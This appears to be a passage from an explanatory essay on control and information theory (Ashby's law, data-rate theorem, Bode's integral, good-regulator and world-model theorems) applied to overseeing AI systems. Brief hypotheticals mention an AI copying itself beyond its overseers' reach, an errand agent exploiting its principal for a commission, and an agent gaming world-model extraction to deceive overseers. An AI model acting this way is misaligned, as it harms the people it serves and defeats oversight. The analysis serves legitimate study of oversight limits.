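Complexity at scale 1 is the entropy of the whole system in full detail. Larger scales are defined by cutting the system into two pieces, then cutting one of those pieces in two, and so on until every part is alone. The complexity at scale n is the mutual information between the two pieces separated by the cut that brings the total to n pieces. Behaviour that all the parts share therefore counts at every scale, while behaviour unique to one part counts only at scale 1.

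By the theorem, a system that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, however one divides them into pieces, as long as one divides both in the same way. The main step in the proof is that if each piece of the system determines its own piece of the environment, then two pieces of the system must share at least as much information as the corresponding two pieces of the environment.

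Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's simplest example is a pair of thermostats in two rooms. Suppose that each room needs heat half the time and each heater is on half the time. Their complexities, in bits, are as follows:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that get cold independently | 2 | 0 |
| Rooms that always get cold together | 1 | 1 |
| Heaters on one shared switch | 1 | 1 |
| Heaters on two unrelated timers | 2 | 0 |

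The shared switch cannot serve rooms that get cold independently, because it has only 1 bit at scale 1 and the rooms have 2. Ashby's original law is enough to detect this mismatch, but not the opposite one, in which unrelated timers serve rooms that get cold together. The timers have 2 bits in total and the rooms have 1, so the timers satisfy the original law and fall short only at scale 2.

Two separate thermostats would do better than the timers even without a wire between them, because each would respond to its own room, so both would switch on when the rooms got cold together. The theorem concerns only these correlations, not their causes. It can rule out a match between a system and its environment but cannot confirm one, because a shared switch with the right complexity for rooms that get cold together might still turn the heat on only when they are warm.

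Each row of the table adds up to 2 bits. This follows from what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule, under which the total across all scales depends only on how varied each part is on its own. For example, seven people who each have 3 bits of behaviour have 21 bits to distribute across scales. If six of them copy a leader, the group has 3 bits at every scale from 1 to 7. If they all act independently, it has 21 bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale. A hierarchy therefore gains coordination by giving up local variety. A single national education policy cannot fit towns with different needs, while towns that each set their own rules will struggle to regulate a company that operates in all of them.

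Norman and Bar-Yam apply the trade-off to armies. They compare conventional forces to muscles and special operations forces to an immune system, which needs freedom to decide locally. The theorem supports part of this, since a force that always moves as one cannot give each village a different response, but it does not show that a freer force would choose its responses well. Norman and Bar-Yam also call for language skills and a long local presence, and the case for special forces depends heavily on these.

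### Bremermann's limit

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued that even modest systems have too many states for any possible computer to control strictly, so teachers and designers should not seek strict control. Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, finds a mistake in this argument.

Bremermann conjectured that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's entire history, could have processed about 10⁹³ bits. Problems beyond this limit are called *transcomputable*. Just 308 on-off switches reach the limit, with about 10⁹³ combinations. Glanville assumed that a pupil's brain has a billion possible states, which gives a class of 30 about 10²⁷⁰ states. He concluded that no teacher could have requisite variety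 for the class.

Fischer replies that Glanville has confused controlling a system with going through all its combinations. A lecturer with eight light switches can set the lights she wants without trying all 256 settings. Experts solve a Rubik's cube in well under 100 moves, although going through every arrangement at one turn a second would take about 100 times the age of the universe.

The numbers are also much smaller when expressed in bits. One of Ashby's examples is a square of 400 lamps, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible patterns. Glanville argued that nobody could satisfy Ashby's law for the lamps because the universe has too few atoms to mark each pattern. But 400 switches can produce any of the patterns, and choosing one takes only 400 bits. By the same measure, Glanville's class of 30 comes to about 900 bits, roughly the content of 110 characters of plain text. Fischer's computer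 screen has about five million pixels with 30 bits of colour each, or about 155 million bits per picture, and the computer controls the screen 60 times a second.

Glanville would have a stronger case if every pattern needed its own response and the responses followed no rule. A regulator for the lamps would then have to store about 10¹²⁰ separate responses, more than any computer could hold. But a person can set each lamp independently of the others, and a cube solver has methods that work from any position. Whether a classroom has enough regularity of this kind depends on the pupils and the teaching, not on Bremermann's limit.

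The limit rules out testing every combination of a large system's states, so engineers test a sample or concentrate on typical and critical cases. Fischer still accepts Glanville's advice to teachers and designers, but on ethical grounds. Teachers who restricted pupils to responses the teachers could match would leave them little room to learn anything new.

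## How much information does control need?

Ashby's entropy bound limits how well a regulator can work by how much information its responses carry about the disturbance, but it doesn't give the amount a particular task requires. Physicists and control engineers have worked out that amount for several kinds of system, including some that keep drifting further from their target until corrected.

### What a sensor is worth

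Engineers call control *open-loop* if it acts without measurement and *closed-loop* if it measures first. A hand brake is open-loop because it works the same way at any speed, while cruise control is closed-loop because it measures the car's speed before acting. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that there is a limit to how much measurement can improve control.

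Let X be the state of a system before the regulator acts, C the regulator's action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the entropy that the regulator removes. I(X;C) is the information that its action carries about the state, and B is the most entropy that any one action could remove without measurement. Each bit of information therefore lets the regulator remove at most one more bit of entropy beyond B.

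Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and someone wants it off. The regulator can flip the switch or leave it alone. If the regulator can't see the lamp, neither action helps, because the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off, so B is zero. A regulator that sees the lamp and flips the switch only when the lamp is on gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If the regulator instead had a button that always turned the lamp off, B would be one bit and the regulator would need no sensor.

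If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the lamp ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the regulator removes the same amount of entropy. But if the lamp is on only one time in ten to begin with, the same rule removes no entropy, even though the sensor still supplies 0.21 bits.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), is short. Take only the cases in which the regulator chooses some particular action c. Within those cases the action never varies, so the regulator might as well be blind, and it can remove at most B bits:

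H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B

Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B

Knowing the action cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the inequality, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information. The result has the same form as Ashby's law with buffering, with B in place of his buffering term K. It adds a way to calculate that term from the system's dynamics.

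B is the best result a blind regulator can achieve across all possible starting points. If B covered only the regulator's actual starting point, the theorem would be false. Imagine a machine with eight settings that is in setting 1 or setting 2, with equal odds. A technician has to enter the current setting. A correct entry resets the machine to setting 1, and a wrong one sends it to any of the eight at random. A technician who can't see the setting can do no better than guess 1 or 2, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 2.2 bits. Seeing the setting lets the technician bring the entropy down to zero, so one bit of information improves the result by about 2.2 bits. The theorem still holds because B also covers other starting points, including one where the machine is certain to be in setting 1 and a blind technician can keep the entropy at zero. So where a wrong intervention does a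 lot of damage, a little information can improve the result by much more than its size in bits.

A regulator also has to use its information well. Suppose a thermometer's errors are as large as the room's temperature variations, and both follow bell curves. A regulator that corrects for the full measured deviation replaces the room's variations with the thermometer's errors. If it corrects for only half, it halves the variance of the temperature, which removes half a bit of entropy, exactly the amount of information the thermometer supplies.

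The theorem requires a probability for each state and a fixed set of actions with known effects, but the system need not be linear. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out that the theorem also covers only a single action. For repeated actions, Touchette and Lloyd count only the information that is new at each step. They present limited entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

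The theorem applies to AI oversight if we treat the overseers as the regulator and the AI system as what they regulate. Suppose there are 10 bits of uncertainty about how the system will behave, and no correction reduces this by itself. If the overseers' choice of correction carries 4 bits of information about the system's state, at least 6 bits of uncertainty remain. But if they can restore an earlier version whose behaviour they know, doing so removes all 10 bits without any diagnosis. They lose whatever the newer version did better, and the restoration has to work in every state the system might be in, including those where it has copied itself elsewhere.

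### Keeping up with an error that grows

A pencil balanced on its tip needs constant attention, because any lean soon grows and old measurements go out of date. The *data-rate theorem* gives the lowest rate at which information must flow to control unstable systems like this. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved several versions of it.

Suppose a car's distance from the middle of the road doubles every second unless someone steers. The driver can't see the road and relies on an observer, who can see the car's exact position and sends R bits a second by radio. At first the driver knows only that the car is in a strip 2 metres wide. The observer can use one bit to tell the driver which half of the strip the car is in, or two bits to tell the driver which quarter. R bits narrow the strip to 1/2ᴿ of its width. The driver then steers so that the remaining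 strip is centred on the middle of the road. Over the next second, the drift doubles the strip's width.

| Bits per second | Width after 5 seconds, in still air | Long-run width if gusts add 10 cm each second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 m | No limit |
| 1 | 2 m | No limit |
| 2 | 6.25 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 | 2 mm | 13 cm |

One bit a second exactly balances the doubling, so the car stays on the road only if nothing else disturbs it. No code can do better, because R bits can distinguish at most 2ᴿ cases, and at least one of those cases must cover 1/2ᴿ of the strip or more. If the error grows by a factor of a instead of 2, the strip's width changes by a factor of a/2ᴿ each second, so it shrinks only if R is greater than log₂ a.

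Most systems can go wrong in several directions at once, and each direction has its own growth factor, or *eigenvalue*. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give Nair and Evans's condition for such a system:

R > Σ log₂ |ηᵢ|

The sum covers only the factors ηᵢ of size 1 or more. For example, a system with factors of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 0.585 = 2.585 bits per step. The factor of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum because errors in that direction die away without control. A chemical plant with 10,000 variables, only one of which doubles its error at each step, therefore needs just over one bit per step to remain stable. This is further evidence against the maxim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls.

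### What the theorem takes for granted

The driver in the example knows that the drift doubles the error. Suppose the factor could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, and the car is between 1 and 1.5 metres to the right of the middle. If nobody steers, it will be between 1.8 and 3.3 metres to the right a second later, so the strip has tripled in width instead of doubling. To offset that growth, the radio would have to carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in that second instead of one. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits for this situation that depend on both the size and the uncertainty of the growth factors.

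The link also has to be reliable. Suppose the radio loses a third of its messages at random, but each message that arrives carries 100 bits. The average rate is about 67 bits a second, far more than the one bit the theorem requires. Yet each extra second of silence multiplies the squared error by four, while a silence one second longer is only a third as likely. Since 4 × 1/3 is greater than 1, the average squared error grows without limit. If the radio lost only one message in five, the average would stay finite. Oversight with a high average rate can likewise have gaps long enough for an error to grow out of control.

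Another assumption is that the observer sees the car's exact position. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations*, extend the theory to observers whose instruments respond nonlinearly to the state. The sensor can then limit control even if the link to the regulator is fast. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) handles disturbances of unknown size, but its method generally needs a higher data rate than the theoretical minimum.

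Linearity matters as well, because in a linear system an error of a kilometre grows by the same factor as an error of a millimetre. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. The simple formula still works for holding the system at a point, if the growth factors are measured close to that point.

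Touchette and Lloyd give an example in which a number x, between 0 and 1, changes at each step to 3.7825x(1 − x). x never settles down, although it would stay at about 0.7355 if it ever landed there exactly. In their simulation, a regulator slightly adjusted the multiplier 3.7825 whenever x came close to that point. It held x there from step 50 until they switched it off at step 150, when x immediately became chaotic again. Near 0.7355, a small error grows by a factor of about 1.78 per step, so the regulator needs at least 0.83 bits of information per step.

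### Stability and precision

The data-rate theorem gives only the threshold for stability. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable with no information. But if someone keeps shaking the bowl, holding the marble within a millimetre of the bottom takes information.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a lower bound on the information a regulator needs. The bound covers noisy and nonlinear systems and depends on how precise the control has to be. If a regulator holding a system in a steady pattern stopped, the system's entropy would begin to rise at some rate. While the regulator works, the entropy stays constant, so the regulator must be removing it at that rate. In their model, the regulator acts by shifting the system's state, and removing each bit of entropy this way takes at least one bit of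 information.

Their simplest case is a switch that noise flips at random. Suppose it flips once a second on average. Without control, the switch would be in the right position half the time. The minimum information rate, converted to bits, rises as the target becomes more demanding:

| Share of time in the right position | Minimum bits per second |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
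| 99% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 |

Perfect control would require an unlimited rate of information. For a target of 70%, the regulator that needs the least information sometimes flips a switch that was already right. It does this about 0.43 times for each second the switch spends in the right position. A regulator that never did this would need more information to reach the same 70%.

The bound applies to the information in the change that the regulator makes, though sometimes nobody has to gather that information. A button that always returns a switch to the correct position moves it only when it is wrong, so the change reveals the switch's earlier position even if the person pressing the button never looks. Leighton and colleagues show that a regulator whose push depends only on its own internal state does have to receive the information.

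Some regulators manage with very little information. The same paper cites an estimate that bacteria steer towards food using roughly a hundredth of a bit per second. It also proves that, at low information rates, a cell that can sense only whether conditions are improving can do no better than reverse direction from time to time, as some bacteria do.

*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) measures success with a cost function instead of entropy and derives a lower bound on the number of bits a regulator needs to keep the cost below a given level.

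### Does an AI system's error grow?

To calculate the data rate needed to oversee an AI system, someone would have to define the system's state, find out how fast it drifts from the principal's wishes, and show that the overseers' messages correct the drift. All of this depends heavily on the system. If an assistant starts every conversation afresh, a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next, so the threshold for stability across conversations may be zero. An errand agent that keeps notes can carry a mistake forward. For example, it might wrongly record that the household likes fish, order more fish, and then treat the lack of complaints as confirmation.

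If an agent's error doubled once a day, the theorem would require just over one bit a day, which a short daily comment could supply. If it doubled every millisecond, the theorem would require more than 1,000 bits a second, faster than any person could read and reply. How fast errors grow therefore matters more here than how intelligent the agent is, although a more capable agent may also act faster. The bits must also be about the error, so a thousand bits of praise from a principal who hasn't noticed it would not help.

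Several recent papers apply information theory to people and AI more directly, but they mostly analyse communication rather than an error that grows. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a chain that runs from what people want, through their limited judgement, to the feedback they give. Later stages can't restore information lost earlier. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) relates the amount of communication needed to the gap in capacity between a person and an AI system. It describes its result as a structural prediction because nobody knows the relevant quantities for large language models, so overseers can't yet use it to calculate how many bits they need.

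*Minimal Oversight* (2026) derives a capacity formula for work that people delegate to AI under a limited oversight budget. Each task is either right or wrong, and oversight changes the error rate. For example, suppose the error rate is 20% without oversight and 2% with it, and the budget covers a quarter of the tasks, chosen at random. If whoever receives the work can see which tasks had oversight, the capacity is about 0.42 bits per task. If they can't, it is about 0.38. Giving the recipient a record of the checks therefore increases capacity even when it doesn't change the work. The paper leaves unsolved the case where overseers use earlier results to choose what to check, as any sensible overseer would.

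### Bode's integral

Feedback that reduces some disturbances can also make others worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode described this trade-off in a 1945 book on amplifiers, before Ashby published his law. Engineers call it the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

Suppose that the error in a water bath's temperature each hour is the weather's push plus the heater's correction. Every hour, the regulator changes its correction to cancel the last error it saw. A steady push of 3° causes an error for one hour and then none. But if the push alternates between 3° up and 3° down, each correction arrives just as the push reverses, and the errors grow to 6°. A gentler regulator might cancel only half of the last error. The table shows how much each regulator multiplies disturbances that rise and fall at different speeds:

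| Time for one full cycle | Cancels the whole error | Cancels half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 12 hours | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 6 hours | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 4 hours | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 2 hours | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The gentler regulator amplifies the fastest disturbances less, but it also does less about the slow ones. Bode's integral makes this trade-off exact. Let S be the multiplier at each frequency. In the version for systems that act in steps,

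average of log₂ |S| over all frequencies = Σ log₂ |ηᵢ|

where the ηᵢ are the unstable growth factors with the feedback disconnected. The bath has none, so the right-hand side is zero, and any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. For an unstable system the average is above zero, so there is more amplification than reduction. The sum on the right is the same one that sets the minimum rate in the data-rate theorem. An error that doubles at each step costs one bit per step in communication, and it also raises the average of log₂ |S| by one.

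This formula assumes a linear system whose dynamics don't change over time, feedback that keeps the system stable and a delay of at least one step before each correction. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes later versions, based on information theory, that hold for any stabilising regulator that can't use future information, including one that learned by trial and error. These limits hold because the regulator chooses each hour's correction before that hour's push arrives, so the correction can shift the push but can't make it less uncertain.

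The damage can be even more concentrated if a system first responds in the wrong direction. For example, when a driver reverses with the wheel turned to the right, the front of the car swings left before it follows the back round to the right. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) derives a minimum for the largest value of S in such systems, whatever regulator is used. If an error grows at a rate of α and the wrong-way response has a rate of β, the minimum is (β + α)/|β − α|. With α = 1 and β = 3, the regulator must at least double a disturbance at some frequency. If β is 1.1 instead, it must amplify one at least 21-fold.

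In other cases the trade-off does little harm. If the weather around the bath never changes faster than once every 12 hours, it doesn't matter that the regulator would double the size of temperature swings that repeat every two hours. Feedforward from a weather forecast also helps. The formula can also change with the regulator's design. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) derives a Bode-type integral for a regulator that targets nearly repeating disturbances, and uses time delays to avoid the trade-off.

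Suppose a company adjusts an AI assistant every month to cancel last month's average error on a scale from too cautious to too permissive. This works well if users' needs shift over a year or two. But if their needs reverse every month, as they might when the assistant serves alternating groups of students, each adjustment makes the next month's error worse. The company could instead find out next month's timetable and adjust the assistant before the students change over. Bode's formula would apply exactly only if the assistant always responded in proportion to the size of the adjustment, which rarely happens when retraining a language model.

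## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

When ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body makes more heat before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, use this as an example of what engineers call feedforward. A regulator like this seems to need some knowledge of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby's theorem is true but much weaker than the paper's title suggests. They believed it proved that a regulator needs this knowledge, and they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

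### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome. S and R together determine Z, and each state occurs with a fixed frequency. A regulator is described by the probability of each response in each state, and it is optimal if no other regulator could make the entropy of Z lower. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, so that

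R = h(S)

for some function h.

Suppose a room is cold on half of all days and mild on the other half. Heating a cold room brings it to 20°C. A mild room stays at 20°C if the heater is off and reaches 25°C if it is on. If the heater comes on every cold day and, by mistake, on one mild day in ten, the room reaches 25°C on 5% of all days, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.29 bits. Without the mistakes, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero.

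The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep one response for each state and drop the rest without affecting the outcomes, which leaves a function from states to responses.

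### How far this is from the title

The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Mrs B is pleased with either gin or brandy, so if Ashby's butler has both, he can toss a coin to decide which to serve her. The guest's identity then doesn't determine which drink he serves, but he regulates as well as a butler who always serves her gin. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call these regulators unnecessarily complex.

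The theorem also uses "model" in a very weak sense. Any function h counts, including one that gives the same response in every state. In the first four rows of Ashby's five-row table, R gets the outcome a every time by playing γ whatever D does, and under the theorem this makes R a model of D. The paper's abstract calls the simplest regulator isomorphic to the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one match, but h can assign the same response to any number of states.

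John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of AI agents, raises a further objection in his LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that receives information about the disturbance, but their proof lets its response depend directly on the state of the system. A device that merely copies the state it sees would count as a model. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

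A controller can also keep entropy low and still fail, as the heating system that held a living room at 5°C did. Conant and Ashby mention two other standards, keeping outcomes within a set of good ones and keeping the average squared error small. They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that can't be measured on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

The theorem can't settle whether brains contain models, because a brain that reacted to each situation by reflex, with no ability to predict anything, could satisfy it.

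### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator some data X instead of the state itself. If X is enough to work out the state, the simplest optimal regulator responds identically to any two sets of data that imply the same state. For cases where X leaves some doubt, he has the regulator maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the data. It behaves as if it had worked out these probabilities and discarded the data, though it might be a lookup table that someone else filled in.

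To show that a regulator must really store a model, Wentworth adds a delay. Suppose an errand agent looks round the kitchen in the morning and writes itself a note. At noon the principal names a recipe, and the agent has to decide what to buy using only the recipe and the note. Wentworth proves that the note must amount to the posterior over the state of the kitchen if four conditions hold:

- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
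- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the agent has to keep some of it until later.
- The agent stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set enough different tasks. For any two different posteriors, at least one possible task must have a different best response.

If two mornings in the kitchen lead to the same posterior, the same purchases are best for every recipe, so separate notes would waste space. If the posteriors differ, some recipe requires different purchases, so the notes must differ too. The possible notes therefore correspond one-to-one with the possible posteriors.

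The conditions under which the agent needs a model are demanding. The principal's requests must vary, because an agent that is always asked for an omelette only has to make a note about the eggs. The possible requests must also make small differences in belief matter. If the agent might think there is a 60% chance of milk or a 61% chance, there must be some recipe for which a spare carton is worth buying in one case but not in the other. Finally, the agent must have a reason to save space. Otherwise, it could store a photograph of the kitchen and wait until noon to work out what it needs to know.

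### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a more specific result in control engineering, the *internal model principle*, for linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time. Wonham (2018) summed up the principle in two assertions for a much wider class of systems. First, a regulator that achieves perfect regulation by error feedback must contain an internal model, which is a copy of the rule by which the disturbance changes over time. Second, if the regulation also stays perfect when the system's properties change slightly, the regulator must use both error feedback and an internal model.

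The simplest case is a constant disturbance, such as a steady hill. In the earlier cruise control example, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% hill takes away 5 mph. A throttle setting proportional to the error always left a small shortfall. Suppose the regulator instead keeps its current setting and, every second, adds 0.05 degrees for each mph of error. Engineers call this an *integrator*, because the setting is a running total of past errors. On a 1% hill it behaves as follows:

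| Seconds on the hill | Throttle (degrees) | Speed (mph) | Error (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.875 | 63.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 7 | 65 | 0 |

Once the error is zero, the integrator holds its setting. The effect of a constant hill follows the rule "the next value equals the present one", and so does the setting of an integrator with no error to add. This shared rule is the internal model. If a heavy load means the hill actually slows the vehicle by 6 mph, the throttle settles at 7.1 degrees and the error still disappears.

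The integrator contains no information about other kinds of hill. If the road keeps getting steeper by 0.1% each second, the error settles at 1 mph instead of zero. A second integrator, which models steady change, removes this error. The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. The proportional cruise control had no integrator, yet it removed nearly all of a hill's effect.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a general version of the principle and find two of its assumptions strong. The first is that, once the system has reached its target, the regulator runs without reacting to it. A thermostat in a draughty room breaks this assumption because it has to keep reacting to hold the temperature in range. The second is that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one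 state of the whole system. Without this second assumption, they can prove only that the regulator models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone. They also point out that the "model" is a correspondence that an outside engineer can draw, and need not be a separate mechanism inside the regulator.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues make the outside observer part of the theorem. They assume that time moves in steps and nothing happens at random. An observer chooses which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if these include a non-empty set of combinations that the two never leave once they are in it.

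For example, a thermostat might turn its heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, in a room that warms by 1°C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute when it is off. Once the thermostat is running, the heater is on only at 19 or 20°C and off only at 20 or 21°C. An observer can therefore describe the thermostat as believing, when the heater is on, that the room is at 19 or 20°C. After a minute of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21°C. If the reading is 21°C, the thermostat turns the heater off, and the observer can now describe it as believing that the room is at 20 or 21°C, which is less precise than the reading but still true.

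Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses and always imply that its goal is met. The theorem has no exceptions because it allows trivial models. It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief. The beliefs attributed to a detective who rules out suspects one by one, however, would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

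### What a versatile agent has to know

The strongest results concern agents that do well at many tasks or in many conditions, not devices with a single job, such as a doorstop. These results bear on an old dispute in AI over whether a machine can act intelligently without learning how the world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it can, because the world is its own best model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that face changed conditions without a chance to retrain, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. The agent knows what has changed and must make a nearly optimal decision after any of a large set of changes covering every relevant variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all such environments, someone who could see all the agent's decisions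 could reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects how good those decisions are. The model's errors shrink to zero as the decisions approach the best possible.

The reconstruction works by finding the points where a decision changes. Suppose a treatment is worth giving only if the chance of disease is above 50%. An experimenter tells the doctor that an accident has infected some fraction of the ward at random. If the doctor begins treating everyone once that fraction passes 37.5%, the disease must affect 20% of the other patients, because 20% of the remaining 62.5% is 12.5%, which brings the total to 50%.

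Decisions also reveal the direction of cause and effect. If the experimenter says that a soap has given every patient a rash, a good doctor stops treating the rash as a sign of disease. A doctor who knew only that rashes and disease tend to occur together couldn't do this, because they would also occur together if rashes caused the disease. An agent therefore can't learn to be this robust from records that don't show which causes which.

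This theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which rules out most errands. Richens, Abel and colleagues drop that assumption in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and consider agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states. The agent can see which state the environment is in and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

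Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time, and someone offers it a choice. It can press a left-hand button and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then succeed if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses the right-hand button for every k up to 69 and the left-hand one from 70 onwards. The switch reveals the door's probability, even though nobody asked the robot about it or looked inside it. For an imperfect agent the switch may come early or late, and the theorem limits the resulting error. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is off by at most

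√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with a failure rate of 10%, the limit is 0.15 for goals of 21 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at 201 steps is about 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while containing very little information about rare events, which may include the ones that matter most for safety.

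Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimized only for the next state need not have a world model. It can pick the best action for each immediate goal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

The theorem needs only a small set of the counting goals, but these are unusual, and an agent that is excellent at shopping could still be very bad at choosing between 69 and 70 openings of a door. An experiment suggests that the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

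*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between two options would succeed at least half as often as the best one, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also covers agents that can't see the whole state, even those for which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent can reach them by wandering at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for slowness could make the result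 false.

All these results concern information that someone could extract from the agent's behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Knowing what people want

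An agent that serves human goals well in many situations must carry information about those goals. The earlier principal has 1,024 possible wishes but sends only a 5-bit message each day. If each wish calls for a different dinner, the agent needs 10 bits to identify the right one, so it can always choose correctly only if it gets the other 5 bits elsewhere, such as from what it remembers about the household. To keep choosing well when the guests, the budget or the principal's health change, the agent also needs to know how such changes affect what the principal wants.

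But none of these theorems implies that the agent will care about what the principal wants. In the theorem about general agents, the goal is an input, separate from the world model, and the same model would help with any goal. For example, the errand agent that earns a commission from one store could use its knowledge of the household to work out which overpriced items nobody will question.

Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. They note that the extracted model should become more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, which is when oversight is hardest. But their guarantee assumes that the agent is really trying to achieve the goals it is given. If the robot wanted people to think the door was reliable, it could keep pressing the right-hand button until k reached 90. The procedure would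 then give an estimate that the door opens 90% of the time, and someone would have to test the door to catch the deception.

An accurate model may also be impossible for people to read. The procedure starts from a list of the possible states and produces a table of probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 2,000 entries. An environment with 30 on-off features has about a billion states, so the table would need about 10¹⁸ entries for each action. The agent's own model is probably far more compact, but we can't tell from the theorems how the agent encodes it. Even in Wentworth's repair, where the note must contain exactly the posterior, the agent can write it in any code.

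## Must the person in charge match the machine's variety?

Ashby's law limits people's ability to stay in charge of a capable machine, but how strict the limit is depends on whether the machine is the regulator in Ashby's game or part of the disturbance. Such a machine may have a model of the world that no person could read, and may act on it thousands of times while a person considers a single decision. Some writers on AI conclude from the law that people cannot stay in charge of it, because human thought is too slow to match its variety.

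### The argument from human bandwidth

The argument often starts with a shortage of signals. Suppose the remote control for a robot vacuum cleaner has three buttons, each of which sends it to one room, and the flat has four rooms. The owner can tell without trying the remote that it can't send the vacuum to every room. Sequences of presses would help, since two presses on a two-button remote are enough to distinguish four rooms. But the owner will only tolerate sequences up to a certain length, which still limits how many rooms the owner can choose between.

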